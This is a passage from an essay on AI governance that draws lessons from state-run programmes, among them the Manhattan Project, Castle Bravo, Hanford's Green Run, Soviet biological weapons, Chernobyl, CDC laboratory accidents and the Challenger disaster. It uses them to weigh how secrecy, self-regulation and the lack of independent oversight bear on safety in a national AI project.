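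Hausman's result should carry over to AI where a fault interrupts the service. A developer loses revenue when its system crashes or ruins a customer's work, so it has good reason to prevent both. But weak protection against theft, like a careless guard at a reactor, costs the company nothing until someone steals the model. The reactor owners also faced an inspector who knew the technology and could shut them down. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how an AI company without such an inspector would treat dangers its customers never notice.

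Konisky and Teodoro's point about enforcement probably applies better to AI, because it depends more on politics than on engineering. A regulator that hesitates to fine a town's waterworks would find it much harder to halt a project that the president considers vital to national security. Their argument about money is less relevant, since a national AI project might get whatever budget its leaders requested. We can infer almost nothing about AI from the size of the effects they found, because only 73 of the 3,797 public water utilities in their sample were federal, and none was secret.

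A private developer could become just as hard to punish. If the armed forces and hospitals depended on one company's AI, the government could not close that company any more than it could close the Navy. Wallsten and Kosec's finding about comparing suppliers is also relevant, because a regulator with several developers to inspect can ask one why it skipped a test that the others ran. The regulator can't make that comparison if there is only one developer, public or private.

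## The American nuclear weapons programme

Unlike nearly all the plants in those studies, the American nuclear weapons programme was both federal and secret. For its first three years it also operated under wartime pressure. Supporters of a state AI project cite it more often than any other case. It was a great success as an engineering project, but its record in managing the dangers it created is much worse.

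The US Army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project and tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. By then it had spent nearly $2 billion, and at its peak it employed about 130,000 people. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* maps several hundred production sites. A company would have had to choose between ways of making bomb material, but the government could afford to try several at once, so the failure of one would not have ended the project.

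Private firms did much of the work in government-owned plants. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium factory at Hanford in Washington state, and General Electric took it over after the war.

The government also kept control of the weapons it built. No president or general has used the bomb to seize power at home, and no American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, though there have been close calls.

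### The fear of setting fire to the air

The best evidence that a state project can take an extreme risk seriously comes from the summer of 1942. At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat more air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, later head of the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low.

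Fusion can spread through the air only if it releases energy faster than the burning air loses it. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at enormous speed, which requires an enormous temperature. At such temperatures, the electrons in the air give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them.

In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a classified report, LA-602. They made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that nitrogen fuses about as readily as the size of its nuclei would allow. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat the air enough to cause concern. They thought it unreasonable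 to expect the reaction to spread, but they admitted that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, and that further work was highly desirable.

Oak Ridge, another of the programme's laboratories, built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion rates. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. One of the experimenters recalled that, for security reasons, nobody told them directly why the numbers mattered.

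It is less clear how sure the physicists were before the 1945 test. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had yet measured the relevant reaction, so the physicists could not rule out ignition. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the earlier conclusions went further beyond the known facts. But Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Bethe said in 1991 he had been completely certain ignition would not happen.

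According to a popular story, Compton let the test go ahead after putting the odds of catastrophe at three in a million. The story comes from a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. Neither number reliably shows what the scientists believed.

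The programme deserves credit for checking whether its own work could end the world, and for doing so three years before the test. But everyone who checked worked for the project. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in another branch of physics, warned that an underwater test might detonate the sea. His message reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. The physicists also had an unusually tractable problem, because they could calculate the energy gains and losses and compare them. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether an advanced AI will escape control.

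### Carrying on without a German rival

Many of the scientists had joined the programme because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that he would not, but made little effort to tell their American colleagues. It adds that the Americans did not accept what they did hear.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Rotblat sailed for Britain that Christmas Eve. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos had forbidden him to tell his colleagues why he was going, so he had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

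By Rotblat's account, most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of those who had qualms, some stayed to see whether the theory was right, some because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a less heroic explanation from Rotblat's biographer, who thinks the British pushed Rotblat out because a quarrel over French scientists had made foreigners on their team a nuisance. In a comment on the post, Groves's biographer Stan Norris adds that Groves was convinced by about the beginning of December 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and tried to limit the spread of this news to keep the scientists working. Whatever Rotblat's motives were, the gag kept his resignation from starting an argument.

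Other scientists objected through official channels. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how the fear of a post-war arms race replaced the fear of a German bomb for many of them. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. Four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard collected about seventy signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. The petition went up through the project's chain of command, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

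People still disagree about whether the bombing was justified. But the scientists' objections had no effect on the project, even though its original purpose had disappeared. The same thing could happen in the kind of race *The Manhattan Trap* describes, if a rival dropped out and only a few officials knew.

Secrecy also failed in its main purpose. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, and the Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. In a letter Wellerstein reproduces, Groves admitted clearing people despite "considerable doubt" about their loyalty, usually because the project could not do without their knowledge. A state AI project that needed a few hundred scarce researchers would face the same choice between clearing people of doubtful loyalty and losing their expertise.

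### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected it to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, or 6 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the share of lithium-6 in the fuel's lithium as 40%. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers had counted on this reaction, but they treated the rest of the lithium, nearly all lithium-7, as practically inert. A fast neutron can also break lithium-7 into tritium and helium and release another neutron, so most of the lithium was fuel that the designers had left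 out of their calculations.

Within hours, fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and one of its crew later died. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, cites a government estimate that American tests might account for 55% of the cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated.

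Kunkle and Ristvet dispute the usual explanation that fallout from Castle Bravo reached the atolls because the bomb was more powerful than expected. They worked for Los Alamos and a Pentagon agency, which had reasons to defend the programme, but they rely on its internal records. They report that eleven days before the test, the designers sent the organisers an upper limit for safety planning that allowed for the actual yield of 15 megatons. A later 7-megaton bomb produced a cloud almost as large, so they think fallout would have reached the atolls even if Castle Bravo had performed as expected.

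They put more weight on the bomb's position on a reef, where the explosion lifted pulverised coral, which falls back to earth quickly. The organisers had developed a way to test bombs on barges in deeper water, partly to reduce local fallout, and an airdrop would have reduced it much further. But the organisers wanted detailed measurements of a new design, which required instruments on land.

If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the well-known mistake about lithium matters less than people usually think, and the planning looks worse. The organisers knew that a yield of 15 megatons was possible, and their own rule was to keep the predicted fallout zone clear of inhabited islands. They still chose an arrangement that gave them better data but more local fallout, and they wrongly predicted where the fallout would go. Any developer could have misjudged lithium-7, but a private company would have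 had much more trouble getting permission to test the bomb within reach of other people's homes.

The public got a misleading account. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bomb, and he blamed a shift in the winds. On 9 April, the task force that ran the test told the agency that the actual winds had differed little from the forecast. The "Danger Area" that ships were ordered to avoid around the site was meant to keep foreigners from measuring the bombs and had little to do with radiation. In May the islanders petitioned for an end to the tests, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. The United States kept testing there until 1958.

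### Hanford and the experiments on people

Castle Bravo was an accident, but some releases of radiation were deliberate. The most thorough account is the 1995 *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton had appointed.

In December 1949 the Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories from the gases they gave off. Hanford's emissions had become too clean for this, so the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric agreed to make them dirtier for a night. Operators normally let used fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, which gives radioactive iodine time to decay, but this time they waited 16 days. Since the iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, a quarter of it was left, compared with about 0.04% after 90 days. They also switched off the devices that removed most of the iodine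 from the exhaust.

The experiment that became known as the Green Run released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine through a chimney. Bad weather kept the cloud over the area for several days. Contamination on some nearby plants reached up to 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term. The committee thought the effects on public health were quite limited, though partly by luck, since nobody yet knew that children would take in most of the iodine through milk. It also doubted that the experiment was much use, because the Air Force's own classified histories never mention it.

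Nobody warned the people who lived downwind, and the government kept the release secret until 1986. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) lists 12 other planned releases at three nuclear sites between 1948 and 1952.

From 1944 to 1947, Hanford's ordinary operations released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine, about 80 times as much as the Green Run. During the war, Du Pont proposed a practice evacuation, but Groves refused because he thought it would destroy the project's secrecy. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, escorted by two security agents, posed as an agricultural official so that he could measure iodine in cattle without telling the farmers.

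Between 1945 and 1947, doctors in the programme injected 18 patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, which would help them set safety limits for workers. With perhaps one exception, the patients did not know what they were taking part in, and they could expect no medical benefit. In 1947 an official ordered that papers on human experiments stay secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

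The committee found records of nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that were unlikely to do harm. Universities and hospitals carried out many of them, so scientists outside the government share the blame.

### An agency that regulated itself

The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army in January 1947 and at first improved safety. Its safety advisers said that wartime risks were no longer appropriate, and by 1949 Hanford's daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. So a state operator can become much safer without an outside regulator. But when the commission later wanted to carry out the Green Run, no independent body could object. Hanford's manager wrote afterwards that his safety staff would resist repeating it.

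In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission to both promote and regulate the new industry. Critics complained that the commission played down the dangers of reactors to help the industry grow. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, gave the regulation of private reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved the weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

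The new regulator had no general authority over the weapons plants. The government continued to inspect them itself until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise on them. For more than a decade, private reactor owners answered to an independent inspector, but the government's weapons plants, which were more secret and often dirtier, did not.

In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent for failing to warn people who lived downwind of its Nevada test site, and awarded damages for several cancers. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987, citing the government's immunity for discretionary policy decisions.

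### State ownership, secrecy or war

The government owned Hanford throughout, which helps to separate these causes. The enormous releases of 1944 to 1947 came mainly from the rush to make plutonium and from ignorance about iodine. They fell once the war was over and engineers had better filters. The war also explains much of the refusal to stop after Germany dropped out, since the United States was still fighting Japan.

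Officials withheld the warnings for the sake of secrecy. The advisory committee accepted that the Air Force had good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, but pointed out that a government can keep a purpose secret and still warn people of the hazard. At Hanford, officials also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. For many years they published no figures on contaminated fish in the Columbia River, partly because the figures might have revealed how much plutonium the plant made and partly because they feared the public's reaction.

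State ownership did harm mostly by removing outside checks. It let one agency build the weapons, judge their safety and explain the accidents. It also gave the programme immunity in court and the power to test weapons on distant islands. A private company with the same contract might have been just as careless, but someone would have had the authority to stop it.

An open, peacetime state project would therefore have avoided most of these failures, but the three causes tend to occur together. For example, the government AI project that Leopold Aschenbrenner wants would begin in secret and in competition with China, under conditions much like those that did the most damage in the nuclear programme.

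### How far the analogy holds

American officials now use the comparison freely. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a commission advising Congress on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The order that launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, also invoked the Manhattan Project.

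The main objection is that the bomb had one customer and one use. No company was selling atomic bombs in 1942, so the government had to organise the work itself. AI companies already have researchers, data centres and paying customers. The US government's success in creating a new industry in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence that a state could take over a working one well.

A nuclear weapon hurts people if its owner detonates it, whereas much of the danger from AI comes from what users do after a release. Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to giving the public such a powerful capability. The nuclear programme therefore offers little guidance on which AI models are safe to sell. It is more relevant to a state project that kept its best systems to itself, as the Army did with the bomb.

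The physicists at the first test could also tell within seconds whether the bomb worked. An AI system might appear to work for months despite a serious fault, so a project that was good at meeting a clear target could declare success too early. Customers might find some of these faults in a commercial system, but probably not one that appears only once the system is powerful enough to do great damage.

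Gibbons does accept one part of the comparison, and it applies to companies as much as to governments. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Gibbons sees a similar concentration of responsibility in the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people.

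## Soviet secrecy: biological weapons and Chernobyl

Americans eventually learned about the Green Run, and people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests could sue the government. Soviet citizens had no independent courts or newspapers, and scientists who contradicted the Communist Party could lose their jobs or their freedom. The Soviet record therefore gives some idea of what a state does with dangerous technology when hardly anyone can correct it.

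The party also dictated which theory of biology was correct. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016), the agronomist Trofim Lysenko used doctored data to convince Stalin that his crop treatment would double or triple harvests. Stalin and then Khrushchev enforced Lysenko's theory and banned the teaching of ordinary genetics. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist and a critic of Lysenko, died in prison in 1943. A few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences, which allowed some research to continue. Soviet biologists risked their careers if they tried to repeat Lysenko's trials and publish the failures, as rival researchers in other countries could have done. Lysenko kept his power until 1964, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular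 biology.

### A civilian agency for biological weapons

This backwardness helped start an enormous weapons programme. Western scientists were learning to cut and join genes, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used weapons work to gain influence and money for the biologists he favoured. He reportedly complained that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The government approved the programme sometime between 1969 and 1971.

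In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Two years later, it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that ran much of the secret weapons work and had roughly 45 facilities. Its scientists tried to breed plague and anthrax bacteria that antibiotics could not kill, and to combine different viruses. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the programme as much larger and more sophisticated than any other nation's.

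Biopreparat told the public that each of its institutes did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. It told employees with some clearance that they were developing defences against enemy germs. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the weapons were for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, that was about 30 people out of 4,200, though one senior scientist thought that anyone with any sense could have guessed.

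Secrecy also kept the Soviet state from checking its own reasons for the programme. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a Soviet delegation visited its former laboratories in 1972, but KGB officers told Soviet scientists that the Americans were continuing it in secret. Zilinskas thinks officials without access to raw intelligence could hardly have disputed such claims. The Politburo left most military decisions to the generals, and only a few of them knew about the programme. American secrecy may have contributed too, because until 1971 US agencies used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. But no available Politburo document mentions those reports.

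The purpose of the weapons is still unclear. The scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed could only guess, and many of them thought the target was China. The programme also endangered Soviet citizens. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus escaped from an open-air test on an island in the Aral Sea and infected a scientist on a passing research ship. She carried it home to the port of Aralsk, where several people died.

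The outside world learned the extent of the programme only when insiders left the country, as Chas (2022) explains. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the agency's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had broken the treaty and ordered it shut down. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to claiming that the programme was purely defensive.

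### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but its spores can kill people who breathe them in. Officials blamed meat from sick animals, put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and burned such meat at roadblocks. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

Soviet doctors repeated this story in the United States in 1988 and reported 96 cases, 79 of them from eating bad meat, and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues thought it plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not investigate in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

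Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues had to work without the confiscated records for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They used a list of the dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives. They documented 77 patients, 66 of whom died.

Both the home and the workplace were known for 66 of the patients, living and dead. Of these, 57 had probably spent their days in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, which ran from a military microbiology site called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and there is no reason those places would form a line. Beyond the city, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

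The victims also included five men who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military training at a base next to Compound 19. Their course began on Monday 2 April, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, for most of that day, and it seldom blew in that direction again that month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 that Monday.

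A very small amount of anthrax may have caused the outbreak. At a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres from the site, the disease killed about 2% of the workers. If inhaling 8,000 spores kills half of people, and people vary in susceptibility as much as monkeys do, then inhaling about nine spores would kill 2%. The researchers' model of the plume estimates that a worker there would have inhaled roughly two billionths of everything released. That implies a leak of about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Other assumptions raise the estimate to nearly a gram.

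The cover-up probably led to more deaths. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the leak, and the victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores. If the army had warned the hospitals at once, doctors could have given antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind, before most of the victims had any symptoms. Instead, medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households and disinfected their kitchens.

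In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". The head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament then cast doubt on this. Nobody has confirmed what went wrong inside Compound 19. Alibek later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it, but he had heard this from others. After the accident, the army closed the production plant and moved the work to Kazakhstan, so the programme continued.

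### Chernobyl

Secrecy could be just as dangerous in a civilian industry. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate the neighbouring town, and they told the public only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts 30 deaths within a few weeks and cites a United Nations committee's figure of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Other UN agencies projected in 2005 that up to 4,000 people might eventually die from the accident.

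The reactor was an RBMK, a type the Soviet Union did not export, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. No foreign regulator therefore had to approve it. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, describes two serious design faults.

The water that cooled the reactor also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons, so when more water boiled, the reaction could grow stronger and boil still more water. Other effects outweighed this one in normal operation, but not on the night of the accident.

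The emergency shutdown could also make things worse. To stop the reaction, operators lowered neutron-absorbing rods, which took 18 seconds to go all the way in. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, there was 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the reactor rose before the absorber arrived.

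Soviet engineers knew about both dangers before 1986. An accident at the Leningrad power station in 1975 had shown that a local surge could damage an RBMK. But the organisations that ran the power stations exchanged so little information that the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why. Staff at the Ignalina station in Lithuania discovered the problem with the control rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other stations and promised to correct it but never did. Many engineers apparently believed that the conditions that made the rods dangerous would never arise.

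The Chernobyl accident happened during a test of whether a turbine could briefly keep the cooling pumps going as it slowed down. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell to 30 megawatts and the crew could not raise it above 200. They went ahead anyway, with nearly all the control rods out. The number of rods still in the reactor was critical to safety, but the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. As the pumps slowed, more water turned to steam. The crew then lowered the rods, which probably turned a dangerous surge into an explosion, although the IAEA advisers accepted that nobody may ever know for certain.

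At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, the Soviet delegation put nearly all the blame on the crew and did not mention the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible and largely repeated it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, spokesmen for the Western nuclear industry, who wanted to reassure people at home, did the same. Six years later, with better information, the advisers withdrew several of the charges against the crew.

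| Charge against the crew in 1986 | The advisers' view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They kept the reactor running below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| They ran all eight cooling pumps at once | No rule forbade it, though the flow through some pumps was above the limit |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it; leaving it off for 11 hours was careless but did not affect the accident |
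| They blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
| They left too few rods in the reactor | This did break the rules, but the crew did not know how dangerous it was |

The advisers still criticized the crew severely, above all for changing the test plan when the reactor was already in an unexpected state. But they now emphasized the reactor's design and the lack of a strong, independent regulator more than before. The state had approved the reactor even though it failed many of the state's own safety requirements. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised report got some of the physics wrong. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the advisers had come much closer to his view.

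Western analysts began the correction. They found that the official account did not fully explain the surge and suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the problem in 1987, four years after it was discovered at Ignalina. The United States had made extensive reforms in response to the Three Mile Island accident, but the head of the IAEA wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident.

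### Accidents at American government laboratories

If state ownership caused these failures, laboratories owned by democratic governments should have similar ones, and to some extent they do. In June 2014 a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government's public health agency, treated anthrax with chemicals to kill it and sent samples to laboratories with weaker safeguards. The method came from colleagues who had used it on a bacterium that, unlike anthrax, does not form spores. CDC (2014) mostly blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior scientists.

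The agency discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had put part of each sample on a plate to see whether anything would grow. The scientist saw no growth after 24 hours and meant to sterilize the plates and throw them away, but the sterilizer door was hard to open, so the plates went back into the incubator. A week later, a colleague found anthrax growing on one of them.

Nobody fell ill, and later tests suggested that the risk had been tiny, but the public still heard about CDC's anthrax accident within a week. *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that about 75 employees might have been exposed and that CDC was giving them antibiotics. A day later, CIDRAP's *CDC monitoring more staff after anthrax lab breach* put the number at 84. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture sent CDC their findings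 on 10 July. On 11 July, CDC published its own investigation and stopped all biological material from leaving its high-security laboratories. A congressional committee questioned its director in public a few days later, and CDC completed its response to the inspectors on 25 July.

CDC also disclosed that it had failed to learn from earlier mistakes. In 2006 the same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories, believing it was dead. It then introduced new checks, but they covered only DNA samples and did not prevent the 2014 accident. Earlier in 2014, another CDC laboratory had accidentally mixed a dangerous strain of bird flu into a milder one and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. CDC's leaders learned of this only as they were finishing the anthrax report, so bad news can evidently be slow to reach an agency's leaders in a free country too.

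On 1 July 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room near Washington found six vials of smallpox that had probably been there since the 1950s. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories may keep the virus, one at CDC and one at Vector, the former Biopreparat institute. The government announced the find a week later, and tests showed that two of the vials contained live virus.

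These cases are a fairly easy test of openness, because nobody was hurt and the laboratories were not making weapons. An agency loses much less by admitting a near miss than by admitting dozens of deaths and a broken treaty.

### State ownership or a closed society

The Soviet state owned the laboratories, power stations, hospitals and newspapers, so Soviet history alone is not enough to separate the effects of owning dangerous facilities from the effects of controlling potential critics. The American state also owned the CDC's laboratories, and staff there made similar mistakes by relying on a safety measure that did not work in the conditions they faced and learning too little from an earlier accident. But journalists and Congress could question the agency, and it published its answers. Most of the harm that the Soviet authorities added after their accidents, such as by giving doctors in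 Sverdlovsk misleading advice, was therefore due to dictatorship and secrecy rather than state ownership.

State control is still partly responsible. No company would have made anthrax weapons on that scale without a government to pay for them. At Chernobyl, the state designed, approved and ran the reactor, and its regulator could not stand up to officials who wanted more electricity. A democracy can also make the mistake of regulating itself, as the United States did when its Atomic Energy Commission regulated its own weapons plants. Private ownership would not have solved the problem under a dictatorship, where a company can hardly publish what the government wants to hide. China's AI companies, for instance, already work under state direction.

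The Green Run is evidence against relying on democracy to prevent such disasters. The United States had a free press, courts and independent scientists in 1949, but they could not object to a release of radiation they didn't know about. A democratic government that classified its AI project would put the public in much the same position. Unlike Soviet citizens, its citizens could punish a cover-up once they learned of it, but that might be decades after the accident.

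## Civil state programmes: NASA, computing and vaccines

A government could avoid the dangers of secrecy by running its AI project in the open, but openness does not guarantee safety. NASA, the American civil space agency, launched the space shuttle on live television, and its engineers could resign and talk to reporters. It still lost two shuttles and fourteen astronauts to faults it had known about for years.

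### The joint in Challenger's rocket

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. The company Morton Thiokol made the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first.

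Thiokol had won the contract mainly on cost, although NASA's evaluators ranked it last of four bidders on design. In a 1977 test, pressure opened the joint slightly instead of closing it. Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems, according to the commission. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", and they objected again in memos in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to the memos.

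The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a partly eroded O-ring, though the designers had expected no erosion. NASA and Thiokol worked out how much erosion a ring could survive and kept flying. In December 1982 Marshall formally accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup, but officials kept citing the second ring as a reason to fly. After a more serious failure in 1985, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it six times in a row.

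Rubber O-rings stiffen in the cold and are slower to fill a gap. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C), while the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage. These included both warm and cold days, so temperature did not seem to matter. The managers should have included the undamaged flights too. O-rings were damaged on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300.

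### The contractor's part

In a telephone conference that night, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. The commission heard that George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by this advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. During it, a senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, recalled that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

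Lund later said that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove a rocket was ready. That night the managers found themselves trying to prove it would fail, and they couldn't.

The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its advice to accommodate a major customer. Hardy's remark suggests that the company could have stopped the launch by standing firm, so private ownership gave the engineers a real chance to block a government's mistake, but their managers did not use it. An AI company that depended on one large defence contract might also change its advice to suit its customer. In the 1970s, however, Thiokol had been less careful than NASA, defending the design when NASA's engineers saw the danger.

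Marshall did not pass the warning on. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman examined NASA's estimates of the risk of such an accident. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

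The estimates for the main engines, which were not to blame for the accident, varied almost as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines would cause a failure on one flight |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the private manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

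The 24 successful flights that managers could point to hardly favoured their estimate over the engineers'. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was still 79%. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman suggested that managers exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or sincerely believed their figure because they were so out of touch with their engineers. An AI company has a similar financial reason to reassure its investors.

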